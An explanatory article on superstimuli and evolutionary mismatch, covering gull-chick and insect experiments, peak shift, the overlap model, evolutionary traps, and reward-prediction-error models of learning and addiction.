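# Superstimuli and evolutionary mismatch: how novel stimuli exploit human reward systems

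## What are superstimuli and evolutionary mismatch?

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The usual human example is a candy bar, which contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could find. Human taste evolved on a diet of fruit, roots and game. For hunter-gatherers, a sweet taste meant ripe fruit, which was worth eating immediately. A candy bar is sweeter than fruit and less healthy, yet many people prefer it.

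Evolutionary mismatch, the wider idea behind the example, occurs when a trait that served reproduction in past environments works badly in a new one. Writers have used superstimuli and mismatch to explain obesity, drug addiction, the appeal of pornography, compulsive gaming and war. Many of them describe the products involved as "hijacking" the brain, which implies that a stimulus drives a reward system more strongly than its normal objects do, and that this harms the interests of the person or animal. Both claims need evidence, and the evidence differs greatly between products.

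### Preferences for cues

Through natural selection, inherited variants that lead their bearers to leave more descendants become more common. Over many generations, such variants add up to complex traits, including organs and appetites. The effect of a meal on the number of one's grandchildren takes decades to appear, and no sense organ can detect it. The variants that spread therefore tied behaviour to things an animal could sense at the time, such as sweetness, rather than to a desire for descendants.

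A cue is something an organism can detect, such as sweetness, that was once associated with something useful. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes the preference for sweetness as an if-then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. The rule's only condition is sweetness, so it applies whether or not the food provides calories or helps the organism have children. It was useful when food was scarce, sweetness indicated a rich source of calories, and fruit left on the tree would soon be gone.

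A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone or something pursues in place of the thing that matters. The sweetness of a fruit is a cue, and it is also a proxy because the eater seeks it. It stood in for calories, which stood in for survival and offspring.

Evolutionary psychologists describe organisms as executors of adaptations rather than maximizers of fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants, including those of close relatives). To explain why a person salts an egg, the useful question is what kind of salt preference humans inherited, not how the salt will help that person have more children. The explanation should also cover how that preference fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the environments where the preference evolved.

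Executing adaptations and maximizing descendants lead to the same behaviour while the environment resembles the ancestral one, but to different behaviour when it changes. Biologists routinely model animals as if they were maximizing their expected number of descendants, and because these models often predict behaviour well, "executing adaptations" could be read as merely a description of how an animal maximizes. But an animal that really aimed at descendants would change its diet once extra sugar began to shorten its life, whereas an animal with a taste for sugar would keep eating it. People in rich countries mostly keep eating it, and many who could afford large families choose small ones. Humans can reason about consequences and act on the result, so their taste for sugar makes it tempting without determining what they eat.

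### How the two concepts fit together

*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines mismatch as any deviation in the environment that leaves a trait unable, or less able, to produce the effects for which selection favoured it. According to the paper, scientists had generally worked without a clear definition. Mismatch arises because environments can change much faster than adaptations evolve, which usually takes thousands of generations. Biologists call this delay adaptive lag.

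Evolutionary mismatch also occurs in other animals. *The evolution of personality disorders* mentions seabirds that eat floating plastic rather than fish, and insects that lay their eggs on asphalt rather than on the surface of a pond. These are evolutionary traps, in which animals choose a harmful option because it has cues that used to mark a good one.

Many mismatches involve no superstimulus. The same review suggests, for example, that a restless, wandering attention may have been useful in hostile natural surroundings and became a disorder when schooling became compulsory. This would be a mismatch, but the classroom is not an unusually attractive stimulus.

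A superstimulus need not be harmful. Deirdre Barrett (2016), in the encyclopedia entry *Supernormal Stimuli*, defines it as a stimulus that elicits an instinctual reaction more strongly than the stimulus for which the instinct evolved. Some popular definitions add that it must be bad for whoever responds to it. Barrett's definition is more useful because it leaves open whether a given superstimulus is harmful. For example, a stuffed animal with enormous eyes may well be a superstimulus for the human response to babies, but loving one does a child no harm.

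### Four routes

Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, describe psychological mechanisms as devices that turn inputs from the environment into behaviour. They write that many inputs now differ in quantity and intensity, or no longer have the same associations with fitness. A food can become sweeter without becoming more plentiful, and the reverse, so intensity and quantity are separate routes by which a novel thing can exploit an old preference. A changed association with fitness is a third route, and drugs and electrodes use a fourth because they do not act through the senses.

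A candy bar exaggerates a cue. Its manufacturer supplies more of the feature that the preference responds to than nature did. Our ancestors never encountered such a food, so their response to it could not affect how many descendants they left, and selection had no chance to set an upper limit on that response. Only exaggeration strictly fits the definition of a superstimulus.

An invention can also separate a cue from its benefit without making the cue stronger than usual. Artificial sweeteners taste like sugar but have few or no calories. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction. Sexual desire served reproduction well enough when sex regularly led to children, but *The evolution of personality disorders* describes contraceptives as "delinking" mating success from reproduction. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* points out that evolved human psychology itself produced the medical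 technologies that let people plan precisely when to reproduce. It would be odd to call this exploitation, since people who use sweeteners or condoms usually know they are getting the cue without the benefit, and want to.

Mismatch can also occur when a reward stays the same but becomes constant and effortless. Appetite evolved where a hunt might take all day and fail, so it did not need strong internal limits because scarcity usually kept people from overeating. A full refrigerator removes that external limit. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* notes that any mechanism for tracking how many mating options a person has also evolved among people who had fewer of them than people do now. Abundance can raise total consumption even if the response to each item stays the same. For example, cheap plain bread could make a population fat even though it is hardly a superstimulus.

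Finally, a drug or an electrode can act on the brain directly. Heroin does so without looking, smelling or tasting like anything that was good for human ancestors. According to *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997), pure drugs and direct routes of administration, such as injection, are evolutionarily new and bypass the systems that normally evaluate information from the world. A drug that induces positive emotion falsely signals a fitness benefit, and people may keep using it after it stops giving pleasure.

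Nesse, in *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse*, adds that such drugs should tend to interfere with adaptive behaviour even when they are medically safe. He also notes that people routinely and safely use drugs to block pain, cough and anxiety, so interfering with an evolved response does not always cause harm. *Psychotropic substance-seeking* disputes that drugs are new, arguing that humans and psychotropic plants have evolved alongside one another for millions of years and that mammals have adaptations for metabolizing the plants' chemicals. If that is right, drugs are new only in their purity and their delivery by syringe, whereas electrodes are entirely new.

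Real products can encourage overconsumption in more than one way. A candy bar is sweeter than fruit, and it is also cheap and sold at store checkouts. If people eat too many, the sweetness, the price, or both may be to blame, and calling the candy bar a "superstimulus" does not identify which.

### History of the idea

The concept comes from two founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour: Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen. In the 1930s Lorenz proposed that much of the social life of animals depends on "releasers", structures and movements whose only function is to set off a response in another member of the species. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) reviewed the experiments that had followed. He concluded that innate behaviour is a reaction to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and never to the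 whole. The animal may sense the rest, but its response does not depend on it.

An animal built this way will accept a crude imitation with the right few features. It may even prefer one that has more of those features than the real thing, as Tinbergen found when birds left their own eggs for larger and gaudier dummies. Barrett credits him with the phrase "supernormal stimuli" and dates it to the 1940s.

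Medicine adopted the idea of mismatch largely because of the evolutionary biologist George Williams and the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse. In the 1990s, they asked why natural selection had left human bodies and minds so vulnerable to disease. Part of their answer was that the diseases of modern life arise in bodies that evolved under different conditions. Nesse's work on drugs applies the same reasoning to emotion.

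A 2007 online essay applied the idea of superstimuli to markets. Its main example was the candy bar. People can taste sugar and fat but not healthfulness, so a company has a strong incentive to make food tastier and a weaker one to make it healthier. The essay also gave a hypothetical example in which a video game that is 5 percent more addictive takes half of a rival's customers. It argued that such competition will push producers to create stimuli stronger than anything in the ancestral environment, even after customers begin to suffer. It cited at least three deaths among people who had played online games for days without rest, but three deaths among many millions of players are weak evidence about the ordinary player.

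The essay also argued that resisting temptation uses up willpower, and that temptations stronger than those humans evolved to resist would plausibly use it up faster. Psychologists have since come to doubt that willpower gets used up this way. The essay did not recommend regulation, arguing that governments cannot necessarily fix a problem even if it is real.

Barrett's book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) went further, offering the concept as an explanation of "most areas of modern human woe". She observed that animals meet supernormal stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, whereas humans make their own. Among the problems she said such stimuli drive were obesity, television, video games and the wars of the past century. Her remedy was awareness followed by self-control, which she said the large human brain makes possible. *Playing on our instincts*, in the Harvard Gazette, reported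 that she also favoured new regulation where public health was at risk. Her account and the 2007 essay describe the same problem but differ on how far a person can resist it unaided.

The publisher, W. W. Norton, presented the book as the first to apply the phenomenon to the gap between human instinct and the world humans have made, which is too generous given the essay of three years before. The breadth of Barrett's list, which runs from candy to atomic bombs, is also a problem. Candy has an obvious natural counterpart in fruit, but it is hard to name a natural object that provokes a weaker version of people's response to an atomic bomb. Propaganda about a menacing enemy, which Barrett also mentions, is a better candidate for a superstimulus because real enemies existed and propagandists can exaggerate them.

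### Three tests

The trouble with the atomic bomb suggests what a claim about a superstimulus has to establish. Three questions cover it:

1. Strength: does the artificial thing draw a stronger response than the natural one?
2. Origin: did the response evolve for the natural thing?
3. Harm: does responding harm the organism?

A superstimulus has to pass on strength and origin. The charge of hijacking requires harm as well.

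Showing that a stimulus is unusually strong requires a comparison, which popular accounts often omit. The fact that people eat a lot of candy does not show that they respond to it more strongly than they would to fruit that was equally priced and equally easy to reach. Tinbergen insisted that experimenters compare responses to different situations, and he warned that an animal with a strong enough drive may react to good and bad dummies alike. A very hungry person may similarly respond to more and less appealing foods alike. Results can also depend on the measure, since how much someone consumes, how much effort they will make, and which option they choose when offered both may not agree. Comparison is harder for heroin because there is no natural heroin-like object, so researchers have to compare the drug with some other reward, such as food.

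Whether a response evolved or was learned is harder to establish in humans than in fish. Tinbergen advised rearing animals in isolation to see whether they still responded to the same features, which showed what part learning played. Researchers can't do this with children, so the evidence has to be indirect. People can also learn to love something, such as a brand of cigarette, without any evolved response to its packaging. The packaging may be very effective, but it doesn't exaggerate a natural stimulus.

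Harm can mean harm to reproduction or harm to wellbeing, and one can occur without the other. Li, Yong and van Vugt (2020), in *Evolutionary psychology's next challenge*, list low fertility beside diabetes and depression among the contemporary problems that stem from mismatch. Depression is bad for the person who has it, whether or not it affects how many children they have. Low fertility reduces reproductive success, but a couple who wanted one child and had one would not consider themselves harmed. Conversely, heart disease at seventy can ruin a person's last years and make almost no difference to how many descendants they leave. To say that a stimulus hijacks a person or animal is to say that it works against their interests, so wellbeing is the relevant standard, and a fall in the birth rate is not by itself evidence of hijacking.

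## Why do animals prefer exaggerated imitations to the real thing?

Much of the evidence on the strength and origin of these preferences comes from gulls, whose newly hatched chicks have had almost no time to learn.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A young gull begs by pecking at its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food in response. In herring gulls and their close relatives, the bill is yellow with a red spot near the tip. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its end than at a parental bill. They did not test the difference statistically, so later figures are more useful.

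*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reports the same comparison in a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm. Chicks pecked the striped rod an average of 20.91 times per 30 seconds and an ordinary model head 10.41 times. Ross-Smith then gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the rate to 17.09 and extra red to 13.94, while extra length (11.05) and thinness (10.50) made almost no difference.

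The four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, very close to the 10.50 that the whole rod gained over the head. Ethologists call this heterogeneous summation, meaning that each feature adds its own share to the response, whatever the other features are. If chicks respond this way, an experimenter can strengthen the response by adding features, even if the result looks nothing like a gull.

The effect was less stable than textbook accounts suggest. In a second test, Ross-Smith removed features from the rod one at a time. The complete rod drew 21.95 pecks and the ordinary head 20.09, not a significant difference. She suggests that chicks respond as strongly as they can once enough of the rod's features are present. That could explain why most of the incomplete rods drew many pecks, but not why the ordinary head drew twice as many as before. The chicks still distinguished between models, since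 a rod without stripes drew only 14.05 pecks, significantly fewer than the head.

The preference also had limits. Chicks responded best to rods about 3 to 4.5 millimetres across, and lost interest in rods 1 or 10 millimetres across. Other gulls may not share all of this preference. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that a very long, thin bill had no clear advantage over a normal one.

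Researchers have not settled why chicks peck at a striped rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith built a model of that view, and chicks pecked at it no more than at the ordinary head. The preference for the rod also grew stronger as chicks got older, although the view from below should matter most at the first feed. Chicks of several species whose parents have no red spot show a similar preference.

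Chicks may instead prefer the rod because it looks like food. Worms and small fish are often thin, reddish and ringed, and Ross-Smith's chicks chose food items with those properties. Ross-Smith also cites Conover and Miller's observation that chicks call when they peck at model heads but are nearly silent when they peck at rods. If the rod is an exaggerated worm, it should be compared with a worm rather than a parent's bill. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third explanation, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired.

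### What happened to Tinbergen's data

In the data Tinbergen published in 1948, gull chicks shown cardboard heads whose yellow bills had patches of different colours pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, the natural colour. He is nevertheless widely cited as having found that they preferred red.

Tinbergen later blamed his method. He had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to compensate. In later publications he described showing every head equally often, but he never carried out that experiment. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate found the discrepancies in them, and students on his course proposed repeating the experiment.

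In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested Tinbergen's guess about his error, using replicas of the original heads. When they showed the head with the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it did not rank first, because the chicks lost interest in the head they saw most. When they showed all the heads equally often, it ranked first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's guess was right, but he should have run the corrected experiment before describing it. In a news report reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate said that the small changes in Tinbergen's successive accounts of the experiment added up to a big one.

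The correction does not undermine the striped rod result, which came from a separate experiment. But the correction shows that differences in how often animals see each dummy can reverse their preferences. Animals might prefer a novel imitation to a familiar object for the same reason.

### Eggs, butterflies and beer bottles

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied how gulls recognize eggs. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred dummies that he painted with different patterns, along with glass eggs, square eggs and giant ones. He and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Baerends and his colleague Drent published an account of the herring gull and its egg in 1982. Gulls responded more strongly to some sizes and colours than to those of a normal egg. When the researchers put two grey dummies on the rim of a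 nest, the gull consistently preferred the lighter one, but gulls did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades.

Koehler and Zagarus had reported something similar in 1937 for the ringed plover, a small shorebird whose eggs are light brown with dark brown speckles. The plovers preferred a white dummy egg with black speckles to a normal egg. Insects show such preferences too. When Tinbergen presented male grayling butterflies with dummy females in different shades of grey, the males flew after the darker dummies more often.

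*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes the best-known insect case, in which male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with a pitted surface. The bottles were also brown and shiny but larger, with rows of small bumps near the base. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on the ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males stayed on the glass until someone removed them, and ants attacked one while it was there.

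The plovers and gulls are better evidence than the beetles that animals can prefer an exaggerated imitation, because the birds chose between alternatives. Gwynne and Rentz showed only that a bottle is enough to attract male beetles, since they did not offer the males a bottle and a female side by side. Popular accounts still often present the beetles as proof that an animal can prefer a superstimulus to a mate.

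### Peak shift

Animals can learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli within days in the laboratory. In peak shift, an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. Hanson demonstrated this in 1959 by rewarding pigeons for responding to light of 550 nanometres but not to a second wavelength. When he tested other colours, the pigeons responded most to one they had never been trained on. The closer the unrewarded wavelength had been to 550 nanometres, the further the peak in responses moved.

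The traditional explanation, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, is that both lessons spread to similar stimuli. Reward at 550 nanometres creates a tendency to respond that is strongest there and weaker nearby. Lack of reward at 560 creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way. The animal's behaviour reflects the difference between them. With invented numbers:

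| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 540 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The response is strongest at 540 nm because learning to hold back from the unrewarded colour weakens the response to the rewarded colour, 550 nm, more than the response to 540 nm. If the unrewarded colour were much further away, for example at 600 nm, it would barely affect responses near 550 nm, and the peak would stay there. Training with reward alone also produces no shift.

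The same reasoning implies that animals should respond least to something beyond the unrewarded stimulus. This is hard to detect when they barely respond to the unrewarded stimulus. In 1965 Guttman first rewarded pigeons at 19 wavelengths so that they would respond more across the spectrum, then trained them to tell 550 from 560 nanometres. They responded least to a wavelength beyond the unrewarded one.

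The shift can be slight. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) trained bumblebees on artificial flowers in which one colour held sugar water and another plain water. They then released each bee among 24 unrewarding flowers in six colours and recorded its first 20 choices. The bees chose the rewarded colour and the next colour beyond it about equally often, which Strang and Muth call a weak peak shift. By the definitions in *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019), it looks more like an "area shift", in which the response leans to one side but the peak doesn't move. Giving the bees a drop of sugar just before the test appeared to weaken the effect.

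### Errors that cost nothing

A newly hatched gull chick has had no such training. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that natural selection can have the same effect as training when it penalizes errors in only one direction.

Suppose that a bird's healthy eggs weigh about 60 grams, that 45-gram eggs seldom hatch, and that 90-gram eggs never occur in the nest. Birds that put effort into small eggs leave fewer descendants, so selection favours a preference that rises with size. Whether that preference stops rising at 60 grams doesn't affect how many offspring a bird leaves. A rule such as "the bigger the better" therefore works as well as an exact one, and may be simpler to build into a nervous system. A bird following this rule would prefer a biologist's giant artificial egg to its own.

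The same reasoning applies to candy bars. It also implies that animals should stop preferring greater exaggeration at the point where that preference would have harmed their ancestors. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the selection that shaped gulls. After seeing an animal make an error, researchers can easily decide that such errors never harmed its ancestors. The argument is testable only if they first work out which errors would have been harmful and then predict where the preference will stop.

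Computer models give the idea some support. Ross-Smith reports that Arak and Enquist simulated simple neural networks in the 1990s, and that preferences for exaggerated signals arose in them without anyone selecting for those preferences. Such preferences can then influence the other sex's appearance. Lindsay and colleagues argue that a bias in the animal receiving a signal is enough to start and sustain the evolution of extravagant ornaments, and suggest treating such a bias as the default explanation for them.

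### The overlap model

Spence's account has to assume the shape of each tendency and the way they combine. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, started instead with the sense organs. They represent a stimulus as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor cell. To find the overlap of two stimuli, multiply their activities receptor by receptor and add up the results. For stimuli a and b:

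a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … 

Let s+ be a stimulus that an animal responds to strongly, through learning or inheritance, and s− one that it responds to weakly. The model ranks any other stimulus s by

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

and predicts a stronger response the larger d(s) is.

For an eye with two receptors, suppose s+ = (0.6, 0.4) and s− = (0.3, 0.5). The overlap of s+ with itself is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and its overlap with s− is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, so d(s+) = 0.52 − 0.38 = 0.14. The stimulus (1, 0), which the animal has never seen, overlaps with s+ by 0.6 and with s− by 0.3. Its d is therefore 0.30, about twice the value for s+, the stimulus that the response was built on.

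Rewriting the formula for this example as d(s) = 0.3s₁ − 0.1s₂ shows why. Activity in the first receptor raises d because s+ excites that receptor more than s− does, and activity in the second lowers d because s− excites it more. The best possible stimulus therefore drives the first receptor to its maximum and leaves the second inactive. Intensity is only part of the explanation. The stimulus (0.72, 0) still gets 0.22, although it is no more intense than s+ by the model's measure, the sum of the squared activities.

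We can build such stimuli by extending the straight line from s− to s+ beyond s+. In the example, extending it by its own length leads to (0.9, 0.3), where d is 0.24. The model predicts that the response keeps rising along this line until the receptors reach their limits.

Loudness follows such a line. In 1975, Huff and colleagues trained rats to respond to a noise of either 78 or 87 decibels and to ignore the other. Rats rewarded at 87 responded more as the noise got louder, and those rewarded at 78 responded more as it got quieter. But with colour and pitch, changing the wavelength excites some receptors more and others less while the total stays roughly constant, so the response peaks near the rewarded stimulus, as it did in Hanson's pigeons.

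The plovers' preference also fits, with a normal egg as s+ and the sandy nest as s−. The egg's speckles are darker than sand and the rest of it is lighter, so a black-and-white egg exaggerates both differences. From this, Ghirlanda and Enquist predicted that plovers should prefer a plain sand-coloured egg to a dark one with light speckles. Koehler and Zagarus had tried no dummies other than the black-and-white egg, so the fit is provisional.

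The model only ranks stimuli, so doubling d need not double the number of pecks. It also predicts that animals will not lose interest as stimuli move further along the line, but gull chicks dislike thick rods and gulls do not reliably favour white eggs. Other inherited or learned responses may interfere in those cases, but researchers would have to identify them.

Three other findings don't fit:

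- **Tilted lines.** Pigeons trained on a line at one angle respond less and less as the line tilts away from it. On the retina, however, all the tilted lines overlap in the same small region at the centre, so the model can't reproduce the pattern. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest applying the formula to later stages of vision, where cells combine the signals of many receptors.
- **Either but not both.** Some tasks call for a response to a light or to a tone but not to the two together. A formula that only adds and subtracts cannot produce this, since two stimuli that each raise the response must raise it further in combination.
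- **Blocking.** An animal that has already learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that someone later adds to the light. An animal trained on the pair from the start learns more about the tone. Both respond equally to the pair, so the model can't fully explain why they treat the tone differently.

Despite these gaps, the model applies one rule to both learned and inherited preferences. In a later review, *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) compared experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found that animals extend old responses to new stimuli in much the same way whether the responses are learned or inherited, and saw no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. A person's strong response to an exaggerated product therefore does not show whether evolution or experience is responsible.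 People could acquire a taste for extremes by learning, over a lifetime, to tell good things from slightly worse ones.

### Images that neurons prefer to nature

Two experiments in 2019 looked for such preferences in single brain cells. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, in macaque monkeys. They used an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's response to a picture, then adjusted pictures to make the predicted response as strong as they could. The resulting images looked like abstract textures and made the neurons fire about 40 percent more on average than natural images did.

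In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, Ponce and colleagues searched for pictures that strongly excite neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area where many cells respond to faces and objects. Their method needed no model of the neuron. A computer generated a batch of pictures, kept those that made the neuron fire most, combined and altered them to make a new batch, and repeated the process. After many rounds, the pictures made the neuron fire more than large sets of natural images did. Some of the evolved pictures resembled distorted fragments of faces.

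The neurons' preferences thus extended beyond anything in the natural images, as expected from the overlap model. Contrived inputs can also produce extreme responses in artificial networks. Neither experiment tested whether the monkeys liked the pictures or would work to see them. A visual neuron that fires strongly helps identify what is in view, but the animal may have no interest in it.

### The cost in the wild

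A preference for a painted dummy does a bird very little harm in a laboratory, but the same kind of preference can lead an animal into an evolutionary trap in the wild.

Water insects provide some of the best-documented cases. Light reflected from a pond is horizontally polarized, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Many aquatic insects find water by this cue, which was reliable when few other large surfaces produced it. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, found that asphalt also reflects horizontally polarized light, and that darker, smoother roads polarize light more strongly and attract more mayflies, whose eggs then dry out on the road.

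Solar panels polarize light more strongly than water does, which makes them a superstimulus for some insects as well as a trap. *Reducing the Maladaptive Attractiveness of Solar Panels to Polarotactic Insects* (Horváth et al., 2010) found that mayflies and several other groups preferred the panels to surfaces that polarized light less, including water. Dividing a panel with white borders, which break up the polarized area, made it 10 to 26 times less attractive. Because the borders changed little besides the polarization, this is good evidence that polarization attracted the insects.

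Few evolutionary traps involve an exaggerated cue. *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) reviews traps in feeding, mating and choosing where to live. A trap can form when a bad option becomes more attractive, an attractive option becomes worse, or both. For example, a meadow that a farmer now mows in the nesting season may look the same to a bird as it did before. Published cases can't show how common traps are, because biologists are more likely to investigate and report an animal's disastrous choice than one that turned out well.

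### Why selection and learning often fail to correct the preference

Some preferences persist because they have never harmed the animals that have them. Ross-Smith describes least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest. Females still prefer males that researchers have given one. Females of one South American frog species also prefer calls with an extra note that no male of their species makes.

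Other preferences are worth keeping despite the occasional mistake. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, found that even natural differences in spot size strongly affect how hard chicks beg. Adults respond to the spot too. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged it on one member of yellow-legged gull pairs, and the partner doubled its feeding effort. The red pigment comes from food, and in some gulls a bigger or brighter spot goes with better condition. A gull that ignored the spot would not be fooled by a painted one, but it would lose information it uses every day.

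Even when a trap kills many animals, selection can change their preference only if they have inherited differences in how they respond. Near roads, for example, mayflies that relied on a second cue, such as the smell of water, would leave more offspring. If no such mayflies exist, or if the population collapses first, the preference will not change in time. A species that benefits from another's preference can evolve too. In some studies, the large, colourful mouths and intense begging calls of cuckoo chicks stimulate foster parents more than those of the parents' own young. If hosts become harder to fool, selection favours cuckoos that deceive them more effectively.

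Learning is faster, but it needs feedback that arrives while the animal can still use it. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, and a wild chick that pecked at a stick would get no food from it. But an adult mayfly lives for a few days at most and never finds out what became of its eggs, so even if it could learn well, it would not learn to avoid laying them on the road.

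## How does the brain learn from reward, and what would count as hijacking it?

A gull chick that pecks at a stick gets no food and soon pecks at something else. To learn this way, an animal has to compare what it got with what it expected. Much of the evidence on how brains do this comes from neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. These cells lie in the midbrain and send fibres to areas involved in motivation and action, including the nucleus accumbens.

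### Reward prediction errors

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

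The neurons can't simply have been responding to juice, since the monkey got as much of it after training as before. Schultz and colleagues proposed that they signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The formula comes from temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s. Data on animal learning inspired it, and engineers use it to train machines:

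δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives, V(now) is the total future reward that the learner expects from its present situation, and V(next) is what it expects from the situation that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate:

new V(now) = V(now) + learning rate × δ

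Suppose the juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, γ is 1, and nothing of value follows the juice. On the first trial the light means nothing to the monkey, so V(light) is 0, the juice produces an error of 1, and V(light) rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and V(light) rises to 0.19. After 50 trials V(light) is about 0.99, and the juice produces almost no error.

The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so it expects nothing beforehand, and the light raises its expectation from 0 to V(light). This rise is a prediction error, and it grows towards 1 as the error at the juice shrinks. Once the monkey has learned to expect the juice, the error if none arrives is 0 − 1 = −1. All three results match the recordings.

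The theory also explains blocking, which the overlap model could not fully explain. Once a light reliably predicts food, the food no longer produces a prediction error, so the animal does not learn about a tone added to the light. Waelti (2001) ran a blocking test on monkeys while recording from their dopamine neurons. Pairing a cue with reward was not enough to make the neurons respond to the cue; the reward also had to produce a prediction error.

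Prediction error is different from pleasure. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) gives the example of a soda machine. Someone who pays for one soda and gets two will be more willing to use the machine again, and someone who gets none will be less willing. Someone who gets exactly one has nothing to learn but still enjoys the drink.

The signal is also crude. The bursts did not differ between apple and juice, and new objects also triggered them the first few times they were presented. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided only by such a signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

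This kind of learning still works when a reward is unusually strong. If a candy bar is worth 3 and a piece of fruit is worth 1, the learned value of candy settles at 3, and an expected candy bar then produces no prediction error. The learner prefers candy to fruit, but the preference stops growing.

### A reward that never becomes expected

Drugs may be different, because many of them raise dopamine chemically, whatever the user expects. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish built a model of addiction on this possibility. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, represents the drug's chemical effect as a surge D, which he adds to the ordinary error:

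δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The "max" means that δ takes the larger of the two values, so it never falls below D. However much the learner already expects from the drug, the drug still registers as better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1 and D = 0.5, every dose adds at least 0.05 to the value of the situation that leads to it. The table compares the juice with a drug whose ordinary reward is also 1:

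| Trial | Error from juice | Value after juice | Error from drug | Value after drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.48 |

Redish set D at only 0.025 in his main simulation of choice, so the drug's ordinary reward explained early use and the surge mattered only after many doses. A large enough alternative reward could still draw the simulated user away from the drug, but it had to be larger the longer the drug use had gone on. Redish suggests that this may be why paying people to abstain works, but only partly. Raising the cost of the drug also reduced simulated drug-taking, but by less than raising the cost of natural rewards reduced their pursuit.

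He thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated drug use. When he made all rewards lose 1 percent of their effect with each dose, values stayed finite and the simulated users behaved much as before. The model depends on the testable claim that expectation cannot cancel the surge, rather than on unlimited growth.

One prediction was that an experienced user should have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. Phillips and colleagues had already seen both in rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Aragona and colleagues later found the two surges in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which the model did not predict.

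Experiments did not support the model's prediction about blocking. If cocaine always produces a prediction error, a rat should learn about a second cue even when a first already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that rats showed ordinary blocking with cocaine. Marks and colleagues reported a second failure of the model in 2010. They trained rats on two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one and reduced the doses from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should keep gaining value because each dose still adds a surge, but the results did not fit that prediction.

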